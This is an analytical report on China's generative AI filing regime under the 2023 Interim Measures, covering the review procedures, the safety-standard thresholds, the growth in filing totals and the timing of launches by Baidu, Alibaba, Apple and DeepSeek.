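# China's Generative AI Filing System and the Enforcement of the Interim Measures

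## What the Interim Measures require and how a service is filed

Generative AI filing is the procedure through which the Chinese state reviews chatbots, image generators and similar services before listing them as fit for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it. A company submits documents and gives officials access to its model. If the officials accept the service, the CAC publishes its name with a filing number. By 31 October 2026 the list had 1,245 services, and another 955 applications had cleared a lighter local procedure, according to the CAC's most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much the procedure restrains companies, and about whether the authorities apply it to all of them, apply it selectively, or use it mainly for show.

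### The Interim Measures

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other national bodies, including the ministries responsible for public security, industry and science, issued the measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and some official announcements of filing decisions use that name.

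Article 2 limits the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Anyone who offers such a service through a programming interface also counts as a provider, according to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public fall outside the rules. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff, or a laboratory can train one, without filing it. Regulators made this exemption explicit after public comment on an April 2023 draft. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) judged in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly lightened the burden at the research stage and eased the worries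 of firms that wanted AI tools for internal work.

Article 17 sets out the filing duty. It applies to providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a condition this report calls the public-opinion test. These providers must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under an earlier regulation, the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms.

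The rules do not define the public-opinion test, but in practice it excludes very little. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and interfaces open to users. Some industry insiders say officials have extended the requirement to products that companies meant only for business customers. A company's main question is therefore whether its service counts as public, and that boundary is blurred.

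Article 17 also does not specify when a provider must file. The 2022 provisions it refers to give a provider ten working days after starting a service to file, which suits a record better than a permit. In practice, officials test models and providers wait for a filing number before launching, although Article 17 does not describe such testing or expressly require a number before launch.

### Three procedures with similar names

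China has in practice added a new review on top of its older algorithm register, but the terminology has not been updated to match. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for local companies, distinguishes three procedures.

| | Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Large-model filing (备案) | Local registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms of several kinds, including recommendation, search and content generation | Public generative AI services that meet the public-opinion test | Public applications that call a model already filed |
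| Handled by | The CAC's online system | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | The local CAC office |
| Review | Mostly a check of the paperwork | Review of documents and tests of the model | Lighter; no security assessment report |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Large-model filing number | "Online number" (上线编号) |

A single product can need more than one of these. Companies typically complete algorithm filing first, and officials then ask those with public-facing generative products to complete large-model filing as well. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual registration system". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 overview from Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes the duty under the Interim Measures as a security assessment plus "filing or registration", although the word for registration does not appear in Article 17.

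The line between filing and registration is also not always clear, because building on another company's model evidently does not guarantee the lighter registration route. The Beijing municipal government announced in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) that a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant had completed national filing in November 2025, although the assistant draws on Skylark, a model from the Chinese company Douyin.

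### One chatbot's path through filing

Suppose that a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public. Following the city's guide, it first notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains a filing form. It then assembles a dossier on the model: how the algorithm works, what data went into training, how the company reviews content, and what the product does. The main attachments are:

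- a security assessment report, which the company writes after testing the service itself;
- the service agreement and privacy policy for users;
- the rules that its data annotators followed when they labelled training examples;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- a set of test questions for probing the model's answers.

The company also creates test accounts for the officials. The guide calls for two types, one with the company's additional review filters switched on and one without them. These filters can hide a model's bad answers, so the second type lets testers see what the model itself produces.

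The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in response to its comments and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the case to the national CAC, which does its own review of the documents and the technology. The company receives a filing number if it passes this review and must start the filing again if it fails.

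Company lawyers interviewed from April to June 2024 described a less orderly process than the official one, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Sources also disagreed about whether a company starts the process or waits for the CAC to ask. Some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced the testing to agencies they could not name. All the insiders expected officials to be concerned mainly with content, but the CAC had published nothing about what its testers did.

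One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. Delay therefore takes the place of refusal in an ordinary licensing system, and it leaves far less of a public record. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a short report of a city press conference, says the average filing time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026. That average covers only successful filings, and the officials who announced it have an interest in advertising their speed.

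After it receives the filing number, the company must show the number and the model's name prominently in the product or on its details page, and report changes to the filed information within ten working days. If the chatbot simulates a personality and offers continuing emotional companionship, separate rules in force since July 2026 require a further security assessment at launch, and another if the chatbot reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

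### What the security assessment measures

Since 1 November 2025, the reference for the assessment has been a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support "filing and registration management", and Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other companies subject to the procedure helped draft it.

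The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight violate "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert state power to pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main thresholds below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

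| Item | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Unusable if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable in a manual sample of 4,000 or more items; at least 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates |
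| Model's answers | At least 90% free of the 31 risks, in a manual and an automated test of 1,000 or more questions each |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing. That probably explains the unfiltered test account in the Guangzhou guide, since a tester could not check the figure without one.

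The two refusal thresholds are designed to counter each other. A chatbot that declined every political question could easily pass the content test, but it would fail on the questions it should answer. Those questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject, so the model must both discuss these subjects and give acceptable answers.

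Most of these numbers predate the standard. They appear in a February 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). Under that document, providers that file should assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report, and a provider that builds on another company's foundation model must choose one that is already filed. Providers were also told to watch for models that might deceive humans, replicate themselves or help create biological weapons. None of these dangers is named among the 31 risks, so a model can meet every numerical threshold without being tested for them.

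It is less clear how strictly officials hold companies to the figures. The standard describes tests that a company or an outside assessor can run, but these are only a reference for regulators. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter data requirements, given how fast Chinese developers release new models. Pi and colleagues also question whether officials have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions.

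### A licence or a record

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a February 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper by Matt Sheehan, compares the procedure with China's long-standing filing systems, which cover everything from construction projects to the colour of cars. These systems normally record basic facts and give officials no power to refuse a filing. Sheehan reported that in 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models", which made the process "more like a licensing regime".

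In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law article, Angela Huyue Zhang described regulatory pressure as easing. Zhang argues that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire for strict rules. Zhang sees the Interim Measures largely as a signal of official support for the industry. As evidence, Zhang notes that eleven firms had clearance within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and that since late 2023 many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license".

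Zhang's article describes the original assessment as a licensing requirement and says that officials relaxed it, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The evidence for the relaxation is thin. It consists of interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, with no count of the firms concerned or description of their products. Some of those firms may have been building applications on models already filed, and firms that do this now go through local registration. This explanation fits imperfectly, because the Guangzhou guide exempts registrants from the assessment report that Zhang's firms were registering.

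The 2024 interviews support Sheehan's view on public chatbots. The lawyers said the old algorithm filing was largely a formality but large-model filing was much harder, with officials testing models directly over several rounds before launch. Bit Wise concluded that regulators can keep a product offline if its content controls do not satisfy them. The article is an imperfect check on Sheehan because its sources contradicted one another on several points and Sheehan commented on a draft. But the lawyers had taken companies through the process themselves, and their account of repeated testing goes well beyond what Sheehan had reported.

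They also gave some support to Zhang's view of where the system was heading. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies.

Pi and colleagues take a different approach but also conclude that the Chinese system is a form of licensing. Drawing on regulations, official templates and register data, they classify it as "pre-market approval" and describe operating without a filing number as illegal. They also find that the consultations and testing with local CAC offices lack "an explicit legal basis". Algorithm filing follows a published manual throughout, while large-model filing adds a stage of negotiation that no regulation sets out. They acknowledge that their study shows how the system is meant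 to work but cannot establish how officials behave day to day.

On this evidence, large-model filing is legally called a record but works as a licence, while local registration is much closer to a real record. This matters because the Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to respond and no grounds on which they may hold a service back. A CAC office can easily be demanding with one company and quick with another without breaking any written rule, so uneven treatment is hard to prove.

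### Consistent, selective and symbolic enforcement

The filing system may work as a licence in the written rules, or even in testing, but that doesn't show what happens across the whole market. Three terms help sort the evidence.

Enforcement is *consistent* if the authorities hold every service that meets the public-opinion test to the same requirement, regardless of who owns it, and act against those that don't comply. The lists would then include nearly all generative AI services in wide public use, from both small and large firms. Companies would open their services after the listing date, even when waiting meant losing a market. The authorities would penalize services for not filing, in most provinces and in most months, with similar outcomes in similar cases.

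Enforcement is *selective* if officials apply the requirement to some providers but not others. Providers of prominent chatbots might have to wait for approval while minor apps launch freely, or officials might act only during a campaign, or only after an unfiled service produces something offensive. The signs would be gaps in the lists that follow a pattern, launch dates that comply with the rule in one part of the market but not in another, and clusters of penalties. Selective enforcement need not be arbitrary, since a regulator short of staff may sensibly concentrate on the services with the most users. In that case, a service's reach would be consistently linked to the attention it receives from the regulator.

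*Symbolic* enforcement produces documents and numbers without changing what companies do. Zhang's account of law as a signal to industry is closest to this, though Zhang accepts that the rules have raised compliance costs. If enforcement were symbolic, companies would launch on their own schedules and file afterwards, or receive approval so reliably that nobody planned around it. Penalties would be rare, or would be warnings after which the service continued as before.

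Of the three kinds of evidence, the list of filings is the least revealing, because a long and growing list fits all three descriptions, particularly as some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen, for example, has offered up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. Launch dates are more revealing, because a company loses something by holding back a finished product, but they are easiest to establish for well-known firms. Penalties are better evidence about small operators. Because the CAC publishes only successful filings, the absence of recorded refusals is not evidence of leniency. The list also doesn't show whether a company passed at the first attempt or spent a year revising its model.

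## What the published lists count and how they have grown

Each entry on the national list gives a service's name, its provider, where the provider filed and a filing number. Provincial CAC offices announce successful filings on their WeChat accounts, and the national CAC compiles these announcements into one list, according to Bit Wise (2024). On 28 October 2026, for example, Beijing's office announced six new filings and a running total of 325, the Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national list had only two editions by August 2024. In 2026 the CAC has published a notice every two months, ten to twenty days after each two-month period ends.

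The CAC omits refusals, withdrawn applications, application dates and test results from its list. Readers therefore cannot tell how long a company waited or how easily a model met the 90% threshold.

The list also seems never to shrink. Article 17 of the Interim Measures provides for cancelling a filing, but each total the CAC publishes equals the previous total plus the new filings. The notice for September and October 2026 mentions a change to one entry's details and no cancellations. Either no provider has ever cancelled a filing, or the CAC counts every approval it has granted, including those for services that have since closed. The second seems more likely, in which case 1,245 is the number of approvals since 2023, not the number of services open today.

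The 1,245 entries include fine-tuned versions of other filed models, so the number of separate large models is smaller. Of the 201 models filed in Beijing as of January 2026, companies had made 109 by fine-tuning models already on the list and had built the other 92 independently, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). This breakdown also helps clarify the blurred line between filing and local registration, because it suggests that a company probably has to file if it retrains a filed model on its own data instead of calling it directly.

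### The totals since 2023

At the end of 2024 the list had 302 services, 238 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), which summarizes a CAC statement. That implies 64 at the end of 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that the CAC added 446 more in 2025. The table gives cumulative totals, and the April 2026 figures are the February totals plus that period's new entries.

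| Date | Filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 (implied) | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The March 2025 figure comes from CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority*. The early 2026 figures come from two entries in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules: *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and a later entry with the same title. The June totals come from a financial news report, 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

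Companies completed about 20 filings a month in 2024 (238 in total), 37 a month in 2025 (446) and 50 a month from January to October 2026 (497). Both 2025 and 2026 started slowly, perhaps partly because of the Spring Festival holiday. The CAC added only 44 services in the first three months of 2025 and 48 in the first two months of 2026. In September and October 2026 it added about 67 a month.

Local registration has grown even faster, from about 9 a month in 2024 to 28 a month in 2025 and 52 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Since July 2026, new registrations have outnumbered new filings. Adding the two columns gives 2,200 "approved" services, but that total combines services that went through the full review with those that went through the lighter one.

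English-language reports use "registered" for both filings and local registrations, which makes the two counts easy to confuse. The 346 services that CGTN called "registered" had completed filings. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) counted local registrations. Shanghai had 187 filings a week earlier, according to 第一财经's *上海市新增16款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

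In the second half of 2026 the CAC began to identify certain kinds of service within its totals. The 124 filings of July and August included seven generative AI services that run on phones, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The next 133 filings included three more phone services, one of them called YOYO Claw. They also included one "anthropomorphic" service, the official term for AI that offers a simulated personality. The CAC had already announced those three phone services in a separate notice in September, according to 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026).

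These eleven services are about 4% of the filings in those four months, so they explain almost none of the growth. The separate rules for anthropomorphic products took effect only in July 2026, and companion services that filed earlier would be in the general total, so the single anthropomorphic filing does not show how many companion chatbots China has.

### Where the filings come from

Beijing's 325 filings made up about 26% of the national total at the end of October 2026. Guangdong, the southern province that includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen, had 230 in mid-November. Shanghai had 213, according to 东方财富网's *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Together the three have about three-fifths of the filings on the list. Shandong, a populous coastal province, had 49 in August, according to iTiger's *Shandong's Generative AI Service Filing Total Reaches 49*.

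This concentration probably reflects where the companies are. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80% of China's AI industry output, according to figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, in *网信产业动态周报*, an August 2026 industry digest. A province with few filings may have few developers, so the regional totals cannot be used to tell whether its officials are stricter or laxer than Beijing's.

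Local governments also have reasons to advertise high numbers, since filing, a procedure meant to control risk, has become a measure of industrial success. Beijing claimed 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, although its 201 filed models were about 27% of the 748 on the national list at the end of 2025. The city may have used an older national total. *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (孙 and 张, 2026) reports that city officials announced a count of 319 at a press conference on the economy in October.

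### Why the number has grown

The growth could come from more products, wider compliance, faster review or subsidies, and each would mean something different for enforcement. If companies were just making more chatbots, the list would grow even without a rise in the share of services that comply.

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that China gained 55,000 new generative AI firms in that period, up 28% from a year earlier. The monthly pace of filing rose by a similar proportion, about a third, between 2025 and 2026. But the CAC added only 240 services in the first half of 2026, so the vast majority of the new firms either offer nothing that needs filing or have not filed it. CAICT's narrower count of AI companies rose from over 5,100 in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025),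 to over 6,600 in June 2026. Growth in the number of products can plausibly explain much of the faster pace of filing in 2026. It is a weaker explanation for the near doubling of the pace in 2025, for which there is no matching figure on new firms.

Wider compliance would mean that companies already running unfiled services had decided to comply. The best evidence for this is in the registration column, where new registrations rose from 34 a month in May and June 2026 to 67 in July and August and 112 in September and October. In July the CAC reported the first results of a Qinglang campaign, one of its time-limited enforcement drives, against thousands of AI products. Operators who had built apps on other companies' models may well have registered to avoid similar enforcement.

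The timing fits, but Beijing was also changing its own procedures in the same months. The city's CAC office runs four "large model ecosystem service stations", which give companies free advice and check their application documents. In July its deputy director, Li Degang, announced a trial that would let the stations handle registrations themselves. Each station's annual assessment would count the number and quality of its registrations, according to 千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026). Staff therefore have a reason to seek out applicants, whether or not those applicants fear a penalty. 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported that Beijing added 106 registrations in a single November notice. Launch dates could settle the matter, since many registrations for products that had been open for years would point to late compliance, but the CAC's totals do not separate old products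 from new ones.

Limited review capacity probably once held the numbers down. The CAC struggled with the volume of filings in 2024, as it did with security assessments for companies sending data abroad. Bit Wise noted that the CAC relaxed the rules on those assessments that spring partly because it could not process the applications. In August, Zhuang Rongwen promised simpler and cheaper filing in an interview reported in Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024). Zhuang also said that regulators would push providers to tighten their self-assessments, so the plan was evidently to keep the procedure but make it cheaper.

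Review seems to have become faster, at least in Beijing, where the average time announced in February 2026 was two months, down from four. Officials attributed the improvement to one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press.

But a shorter wait does not by itself raise the pace of approvals for long. If companies submit the same number of applications each month, cutting the wait by two months produces a one-time gain of two months' worth of approvals. At the 2025 pace of 37 a month, a nationwide cut of that size would have added about 75 filings. The first ten months of 2026 brought about 125 more filings than the 2025 pace would have. Faster review could therefore explain over half of the excess if every province had matched Beijing, and much less if Beijing was unusual. The effect would last longer if a large backlog had built up and officials could now clear more cases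 each month, but the CAC does not publish the number of pending applications.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Beijing announced its shorter wait while the national list was growing slowly, and the sharp rise came from May onwards. The city's own total rose by only 43 between late February and late July, then by 60 in the next two months. Some of these jumps may reflect when offices release their batches. Guangdong, for instance, added 36 filings in one notice on 24 November, bringing its total to 266, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

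Subsidies give companies another reason to file. Shenzhen's Longgang district offers a one-off payment of 2 million yuan for each high-performing model that passes national filing, under its measures to support AI (*关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施*). At most ten models can receive the payment, which limits the district's spending to 20 million yuan. Longgang also gives vouchers to businesses that buy filed models. The vouchers could matter more than the payments, because they make a filing number useful to developers that sell only to other companies and might otherwise have no need to file.

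Zhuhai, also in Guangdong, proposed a different incentive in *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施*, a March 2025 draft. The city would pay up to 50% of a company's computing costs, or up to 60% if the company had completed a filing, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year. A company that spent 10 million yuan on computing could receive an extra 1 million for having filed, but one that spent 20 million could reach the limit without filing.

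Such sums might persuade a small developer to file early or to file a product that few people use, but they are too local and limited to explain a national rise from 20 filings a month to 50. The most convincing explanations for the growth in filings are more products and greater review capacity. Pressure from the campaign probably contributed to the late surge in registrations.

### Why the totals give no compliance rate

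A compliance rate would be the number of services that have filed divided by the number that should have filed. Nobody has published a count of services that should have filed, and it would be hard to produce because the public-opinion test is vague and internal use is exempt. The number that have filed is also uncertain if the list still includes services that have shut down.

The best-known estimate of the share of Chinese models that have filed can understate compliance. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 large models and that about 45% of them had filed, according to Bit Wise. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public. Leaving models unfiled does not break the rules if they stay in the laboratory, but counting them lowers the filing rate.

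Forty-five percent of 305 is about 137 models. If none of the 60 research models had filed, then 137 of the other 245 had, or about 56%. This is still not a compliance rate, because some of the 245 may have served only their owners' staff or business customers, and others may have been waiting for approval before opening to the public.

Later counts do not solve the problem. China Daily reported in July 2025 that 1,509 large models had been released in China, but a released model is not necessarily a public service, and one model can support many services. To make a usable estimate, researchers would have to start with products that people in China can open, such as a sample of apps from the main app stores, and then establish which of them generate content and whether each of those has a filing or a registration.

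## Which services launched after approval and which were delayed

Launch dates are more direct evidence of enforcement than the totals, because a company has little reason to delay a launch and lose users, revenue and feedback unless it expects the authorities to enforce the rule. But a company may also hold a product back because it does not work well enough yet or because the company is short of computing power. A delay is therefore good evidence about filing only if something ties it to approval, such as a company statement that it was waiting for the regulator or a public launch within hours of approval.

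### Ernie Bot and the first approvals

Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, was delayed and then launched after approval. Baidu unveiled it on 16 March 2023 and lost $3 billion in market value, according to Taylor's *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023). Users initially needed an invitation, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*, a report translated from 36Kr. In June the CAC included Ernie Bot in a published batch of 41 algorithm filings, but Baidu still did not open it to everyone. In August Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said the company was waiting for regulators to approve a large-scale rollout, according to China Daily's *Baidu doubles down on LLM race*.

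Baidu received clearance late on 30 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. It announced the approval at around 11 p.m. and made the app available for download immediately.

Filing explains only part of Ernie Bot's five-and-a-half-month delay. When Baidu unveiled the service, the CAC had not yet published even a draft of the rules, and the company may have wanted a limited trial first. By August, though, Baidu was evidently waiting for approval.

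Investors had not taken that approval for granted. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% on the news, and those of SenseTime, another AI company cleared that night, rose by as much as 7.3%, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023). One analyst called the news "a positive surprise to the Street".

The CAC cleared eight organisations that night, five in Beijing and three in Shanghai. The table, based mostly on KrASIA's account, shows what each had released beforehand.

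| Organisation | Released before approval |
|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie Bot, by invitation |
| Douyin Group (part of ByteDance) | Doubao, a chatbot in "external testing" from 17 August |
| Zhipu AI | Open-source models, access for developers and a consumer app |
| Baichuan | Language models in June and July, and one for corporate users in August |
| SenseTime | SenseChat, a chatbot in restricted or test form |
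| MiniMax | Glow, a virtual chat app, and Inspo, another generative AI product |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zidong Taichu, a model used in healthcare, logistics and government |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Open-source models in its Intern series |

Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan all announced early on 31 August that they were removing "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels from their chatbots, according to Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*. Approval is by far the best explanation for the timing, since four competing developers are unlikely to have finished their products on the same night. The Academy of Sciences had clearance for Taichu but had not yet introduced the service, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

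Some reports, including Dao Insights' *Alibaba joins big tech firms in releasing AI chatbot to public*, count eleven firms in this first group rather than eight. The additional three are probably Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek, which had reportedly also obtained approval, according to Global Times' *Chinese ChatGPT rivals start to open access to general public* (2023). None is based in Beijing or Shanghai, which may be why the count of eight omits them.

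Alibaba followed on 13 September. Its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, had been in testing since April, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens AI model to public*. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) reported that Alibaba's cloud unit said it opened the model to the mass market after the authorities approved its registration.

Alibaba's last two weeks of waiting are in one way better evidence than Baidu's five months, because some of its Chinese rivals were already open to the public. Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime began signing up users on 31 August, while Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, was still waiting. Until then, a company lost little to its Chinese rivals by keeping its service closed, since theirs were closed too, and people in China needed a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT.

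### What companies did while they waited

Companies held back their chatbots more than their models. Zhipu AI and the Shanghai laboratory had released open-source models months before they had approval for a public service. Publishing a model for other developers to download and run is arguably not a service, so the Interim Measures may not have applied to these releases.

Companies could also sell AI to businesses. Bloomberg reported that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were all building AI into their cloud platforms, where products for companies faced less government scrutiny. But some of these sales were restricted too. Li told investors that the August approval had also allowed Baidu to open Ernie's programming interface to business customers, according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Baidu probably waited because those customers could use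 the interface to build products for the public.

A company with customers in other countries can also launch there first, as Apple did.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024. It released the first features in the United States that October but left them out of iPhones sold in mainland China. More than two years later, they had not reached the Chinese public. On 8 December 2026, Apple issued a near-final test version of iOS 27.3, the update that contains them, and the full release was likely the following week, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026).

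The CAC cleared Apple Intelligence for phones in July 2026, and Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported the approval on 15 July. Apple still needed another clearance before it could offer the features to consumers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a reposted article that draws on Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post.

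That clearance came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks. On 29 September the ministry renewed the licence for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone. The new licence records, published in mid-October, included filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and for two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). ChinaTechNews reported that the ministry's permits also covered the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones.

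Developers in China received a test version on 4 November, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Five days later, 第一财经 reported that Apple had also completed filing for tablets and laptops. The same headline appears beside its article *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Yet on 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) described iPads and Macs as still awaiting approval. The article may have repeated what Apple said before the November filing, or those devices may need a second permit, as the phones did.

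The planned launch will give Chinese users writing tools, live translation, photo editing and notification summaries, but not the rebuilt Siri assistant that Apple introduced in June 2026. Qwen replaces ChatGPT, and requests that need a remote computer go to servers in China. Phones sold on the mainland also download a content filter and keep the Chinese version of the features when taken abroad, according to MacDailyNews.

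The planned Chinese release comes about 26 months after the American one. The last five of those months fall after the CAC's clearance, so filing cannot explain them. The ministry renewed the iPhone Duo's licence roughly eleven weeks after the clearance, and preparation and testing will have taken about eleven more.

The causes of the first 21 months of delay are harder to separate. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed Chinese partners before it could offer anything comparable to the American version. It chose Alibaba and, reportedly, Baidu. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) attributes the delay to both the partnership and the approval.

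Apple's filing number may indicate how long approval took. It contains the digits 20250616, which look like 16 June 2025, though China Daily does not explain them. Qwen's number contains 20230901, which would be 1 September 2023, twelve days before Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen to the public. If the digits are a date, Apple's filing had reached some official stage about 13 months before the CAC's clearance became public. That gap would be exceptionally long compared with Beijing's earlier average of four months, even though Apple filed in Shanghai and its product is unusually complex.

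Politics could explain such a gap. The United States and China were in dispute over tariffs and technology for much of the period, and Beijing could withhold approval for Apple. The timing is compatible with this explanation, but without reasons or application dates from the CAC, it is impossible to tell a political delay from a slow review.

Foreign ownership alone did not prevent a company from completing the filing. Mercedes-Benz completed it for its assistant eight months before Apple did, and the Beijing municipal government called the assistant one of the first models from a foreign company to be filed. Apple may have waited because it is American while Mercedes-Benz is German, because far more people would use its product than an in-car assistant, or for some other reason.

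Apple's wait is strong evidence that the approval requirement constrains large companies. Huawei and other Chinese phone makers already offered AI features, and Apple had a finished product on sale elsewhere, but it still did not turn the features on for Chinese customers.

### Launch dates compared with filing dates

For five of the six services below, the dates are consistent with a company that waited for approval. The exception is DeepSeek.

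| Service | Earlier limited or foreign release | Approval or filing | Opening to the mainland public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | By invitation, 16 March 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 |
| SenseChat | Restricted or test version, 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 |
| Doubao | "External testing", 17 August 2023 | 30 August 2023 | By 31 August 2023 |
| Tongyi Qianwen | Test version, April 2023 | By 13 September 2023 | 13 September 2023 |
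| DeepSeek | None known | By 31 March 2025 | Probably December 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence | United States, October 2024 | July 2026 for phones, November 2026 for tablets and laptops | Expected in mid-December 2026 |

DeepSeek released its first general chat model on 2 December 2023, with a web version that censored its answers to comply with Chinese rules, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepSeek*, a wiki page. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the services that had completed large-model filing by 31 March 2025, the earliest firm date available. The company could therefore have filed before it opened the chatbot or up to 16 months afterwards.

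DeepSeek's algorithm filing, usually dated to June 2024, does not narrow this range because it belongs to the older register. Ernie Bot, for example, had an algorithm filing more than two months before Baidu could open it to the public. The censored web version shows only that DeepSeek was taking the content rules into account from the start, which it had to do whether or not it had a filing number.

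### Services that may have opened first

No prominent service in these accounts clearly opened to the public while the rules were in force and filed only later, though a few nearly fit this pattern.

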